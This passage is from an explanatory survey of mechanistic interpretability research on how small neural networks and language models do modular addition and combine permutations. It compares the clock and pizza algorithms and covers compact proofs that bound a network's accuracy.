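These belong to 60°, the position of 2, and 9 + 5 is indeed 2 modulo 12. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one circle is therefore imprecise. A second circle, on which each number is 150° further round than the last, puts different numbers next to each other:

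| Answer | Score, 30° steps | Score, 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1. The network that adds modulo 113 uses five such circles, which Nanda and colleagues identify by their frequencies.

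Part of their evidence is that the network's weights and activity repeat at these frequencies. The output weights use ten directions in the network's activity, which, under their explanation, should hold the cosine and sine of the combined angle on each of the five circles. These cosines and sines explained between 93% and 98% of the variation along each direction. A formula with a single frequency also explained over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons.

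They then replaced those 433 neurons with their formulas. The network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3%, and its accuracy didn't change. When they removed everything except the five frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%. Removing the ten directions instead made the network perform worse than guessing. Few ablation studies get results this clear, since removing the unexplained part of a network usually harms it.

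Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues compared individual parts of the network with their description and replaced parts one at a time, but didn't run the described steps together to see whether the errors add up. The description also passed when Palumbo and colleagues tested it on this network against their own axioms.

### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a similar network can add in another way. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". Both represent numbers as points on circles. The clock multiplies the cosines and sines of the two inputs, while the pizza averages the two points and gets the answer from the midpoint's position.

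On the 12-hour circle, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is at 210°, halfway between the centre and the edge. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on the line through 30° and 210°. Doubling either angle gives 60°, the position of 2. ReLU neurons can do this doubling approximately because they can compute absolute values, and

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

For 210°, the left side is 0.37 and the right side is 0.5. The trained network uses a more complicated version of this approximation.

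The pizza has a weakness that the clock doesn't. The numbers 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is at the centre. So is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the correct answers are 2 and 4. In general, the clock's score for an answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The pizza's score is the same, multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. These are the scores that the correct answer gets for several pairs that add up to 2:

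| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 and 4 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, and pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. Their pizza network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

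### Telling the two apart

The clock and pizza algorithms both give the right answers, use circles and produce periodic activity, so most of the original evidence for the clock would also fit the pizza. Zhong and colleagues therefore looked for measurements that should differ between the two.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in each input's representation. The pizza algorithm adds the two representations, so the same small change to either has the same effect. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effects can differ. In 2 × 5, for example, adding 0.1 to the 2 raises the product by 0.5, while adding 0.1 to the 5 raises it by 0.2. A second measurement, distance irrelevance, is low if the correct answer's score depends mainly on the distance between the inputs a and b, as expected for the pizza algorithm.

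A network with constant attention, which can't use attention to multiply, had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while an ordinary transformer had 33.36% and 0.85. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

A researcher who had considered only the clock formula might have mistaken the 75% fit for evidence supporting it. The clock and pizza formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so over all pairs and answers each explains about 8/π², or 81%, of the variation in the other. The clock formula explains 95% of the variation in the logits of Nanda and colleagues' network, more than it could explain in a pure pizza network.

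When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of attention, networks tended to change from pizza to clock, and some seemed to combine the two. But only 34% of their one-layer transformers had clearly circular representations, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did. Many of the others also added perfectly, by methods the researchers left for future study, so both labels may be wrong for a given network.

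### One algorithm or two

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and one of their pizza networks, and examined the values that enter a group of neurons before the ReLU. In both networks, these values formed a filled disc, as the midpoints in a pizza do, whereas a clock should have produced a circle. They found the same pattern in hundreds of other networks.

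This is good evidence against a pure clock at that point in the network, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of network compute in the same way. The researchers' own measurements of gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between the two kinds, although neither of the older measurements could separate every pair of networks. In the networks with ordinary attention, they also found a few neurons that responded directly to a + b. Nanda and colleagues' main evidence for the combined angle came from activity after the ReLU, so both groups' observations can be correct.

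*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network can compute sums without attention. If a network only adds its two inputs and applies ReLU, and its weights follow certain cosine formulas, the probability that it gives the right sum approaches 1 as the network gets wider. The proof doesn't show that training produces those weights.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, place both algorithms under a broader label, the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The ordinary theorem gives a way to find a number from its remainders. For example, 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer on a 12-hour clock must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which limits the answer to 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is on both lists. McCracken and colleagues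 argue that each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers, though less sharply, and that the frequencies together leave one answer.

The broader label fits more networks but predicts less about each one. For example, it doesn't predict whether the correct answer's score depends on the distance between a and b. Similarly, ripple-carry and carry-lookahead circuits are both adders, but an engineer who wants to know how long the carry takes needs the narrower name. The papers don't make this comparison, but it suggests that the disagreement is partly about how specific a label should be.

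Correctly identifying a network's algorithm doesn't determine which components carry it out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed only how training adjusted each neuron, and the effective number of neurons in use rose from 154 to 254 out of 256. The algorithm stayed the same, though test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The number of components can also vary in language models. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 Small needs three attention heads to carry the answer in the "Mary and John" task, while each of five retrained versions needs two.

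### Networks that combine permutations

Another dispute concerns networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. Given two of them, the network must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in order. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine this way a group, and addition modulo 12 is another example.

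Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for any finite group. It replaces each permutation with a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one permutation after the other. The network multiplies the matrices of its two inputs and gives the highest score to the permutation whose matrix matches the product. Rotations on a circle are a special case. The simplest example for permutations uses 1 × 1 matrices, with 1 for a permutation made up of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Two odd permutations give (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the answer must be even, which rules out the 60 odd permutations among the 120 candidates.

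Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and proposed that it uses a different algorithm, based on sets of permutations called cosets. One coset contains the 24 permutations that move the first object to third place. In their account, the two inputs' contributions to a neuron cancel when the answer belongs to that neuron's coset. When they don't cancel, the neuron raises the scores of permutations outside the coset.

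Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both sets of observations held in every network they examined. Each neuron's weights came from one kind of matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and were roughly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had said. But both observations concern single neurons, and neither account fully explained how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the ReLU step worked. Stander and colleagues' coset account allowed many choices of weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

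An example with three objects shows how the unified account works. Suppose permutation y swaps places 1 and 2, and then x swaps places 2 and 3. Give the three places the numbers 0, 1 and 3. The network has a neuron for each starting place i and each final place j. Permutation y moves the object at i to some place m, and x fills j from some place n. The neuron computes

ReLU(number of n − number of m)

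and subtracts the result from the score of every candidate that moves i to j. If y and x together really move i to j, then m and n are the same place and the neuron subtracts nothing. These are the totals for all six candidates:

| Where objects 1, 2 and 3 end up | Total subtracted |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (correct) | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 |

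The candidate that leaves everything in place keeps object 2 in place 2. But y moves object 2 to place 1, which has the number 0, and x fills place 2 from place 3, which has the number 3. The neuron therefore subtracts 3. Each input affects a neuron only through where one place goes, which explains the cosets. The rule is also linear in the permutation matrices, which explains the earlier finding about matrices.

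Wu and colleagues' unified account also explained why networks learned one type of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another of the same size, a pattern that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Under this account, the common type needs at least 25 neurons and the rarer one needs 100.

Interventions had not settled the dispute. Stander and colleagues had changed parts of their networks and got results consistent with the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network they knew that explanation could not fit, and the results went in the same direction.

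### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues instead used compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers use an explanation of a network to write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. They judge the explanation by how close this minimum is to the real accuracy and how much computation the program needs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

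Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 16.8 million possible inputs. Each transformer has one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 makes the head attend to it about 3.4 times as strongly.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
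| Try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.31% | 2²⁵, about 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹, about 2 million |

The middle proof saves work by checking simpler inputs. For the input 10, 20, 50, 30, it checks inputs that have 50 as the largest number, 30 as the last, and at most one other number, 10 or 20. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right.

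The proof that needs the least computation replaces some of the network's calculations with simpler ones and allows for the worst possible difference between the two. Ordinary ablation might set an unexplained part to its average, but a proof must hold even for the most harmful value the part could take. This can make the bound very loose. Suppose two parts of a network contribute y and −y to a score, where y is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0. Minimizing each part separately gives 0 and −10, so the proof guarantees only that the sum is at least −10.

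Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same type gave tighter bounds for networks that followed the explanation more closely. The bound therefore reflects both how closely a network follows the explanation and how accurate the network is.

### What the bound settled

For permutations of five objects, Wu and colleagues began each proof by building an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. They calculated the correct answer's lead in this network and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is 5 and the difference can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If the difference could reduce it by 6, the input doesn't count towards the bound, even though the real network may still get it right. Under the unified account, the lead is the same for every pair of permutations, so the program needs to run the idealised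 network only once.

The researchers tested 100 trained networks. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that every network was 100% accurate. Proofs based on the unified account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks (at least 95% for 45 of them) and 0% for most of the rest, so the average is misleading. Proofs based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

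When Wu and colleagues looked into the failures, they found that many of those networks departed from their explanation. Some had neurons that should have shared the same set of numbers but didn't, and others lacked some of the necessary neurons. The proofs therefore exposed gaps that weren't visible from the single-neuron observations, which held in every network.

The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks. It depends on how the informal explanation was turned into a program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have been unnecessarily pessimistic. A low bound is like a result of "unknown" in a hardware equivalence check, because either the explanation is wrong or the proof is too crude.

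Even a high accuracy bound is weaker than a proof of equivalence. RTLREX's proofs cover every input, while a 95% guarantee allows errors on one input in twenty. The guarantee also covers only the network's answers, not its internal steps. Trying every input gives the tightest possible bound without explaining anything, so a bound supports an account of how the network works only if it is tight and takes little computation to prove.

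### Arithmetic in language models

Researchers know much less about how language models do arithmetic than about how networks trained only on arithmetic do it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that language models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines circles with a line along which the numbers increase. In one model, MLP layers 14 to 18 mainly read the helices of the two inputs, and layers 19 to 27 mainly read the helix of the sum and affect the logits.

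The paper reports what it calls compelling evidence that key components turn the two helices into the helix of the sum, but says the exact mechanism is unknown. The researchers suspect the models use the same trigonometric identities as the clock. They found that the helix of the sum had less effect on the output in Llama-3.1-8B than in other models, and warn that models of different sizes may use different algorithms.

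Another explanation is that a language model adds by combining many heuristics. For example, one neuron might favour sums between 150 and 180, and another might favour sums that end in 4. Together, enough of these rules could single out one answer. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart by looking at single neurons, because favouring sums that end in 4 is itself a periodic pattern, with a period of 10. In McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, separate groups of neurons also each narrow down the answer. As with permutations, evidence about how the neurons combine would be more useful.

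More recent work suggests that a model can reuse one method for several kinds of addition. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and others found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as "What month is six months after August?" August is month 8, and 8 + 6 is 14, which corresponds to February. The mechanism uses periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, whereas an analyst who knew only that months repeat every 12 might have expected a clock with 12 positions.

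*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a general mechanism like this gives some reason to trust the model on untested sums, provided the model keeps using the mechanism and the mechanism keeps controlling the answer. Tests on a sample of questions can provide evidence that these conditions hold, but a guarantee for all questions would need something like a compact proof.

### Why proofs are hard to scale

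A wire in a digital chip counts as either 0 or 1, and each gate restores its output to a clear voltage, so small disturbances normally disappear before they reach the next gate. A neural network's activations vary continuously, and a small difference between them and the values an explanation predicts can pass through every later step. A proof that the explanation is correct must bound this difference, and even the rounding errors of the computer that runs the network.

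These limits grow quickly when a proof combines several steps. Gross and colleagues tried to simplify three matrices in their attention head separately. The simplifications caused little error in practice, but the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger, which made the resulting bound useless. They suspect that real networks often have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. One response they suggest is to estimate typical behavior instead of guaranteeing the worst case, but this could miss the rare exception that a hardware solver is built to find.

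The number of inputs is another obstacle. Gross and colleagues used sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length at which they could try every input. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. A compact proof can avoid listing them, but researchers still have to define the correct output for each one. This is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but there is no general way to do it for ordinary text.

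People also have to write the proofs. Wu and colleagues report that Yip and others produced efficient error bounds for modular addition after working out in detail how the ReLU neurons in one small network approximate an integral. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this manual work as the main bottleneck for larger models. It explores deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features across several layers at once. The researchers still need to better understand what the attention heads copy before they can turn the approach into a formal proof.
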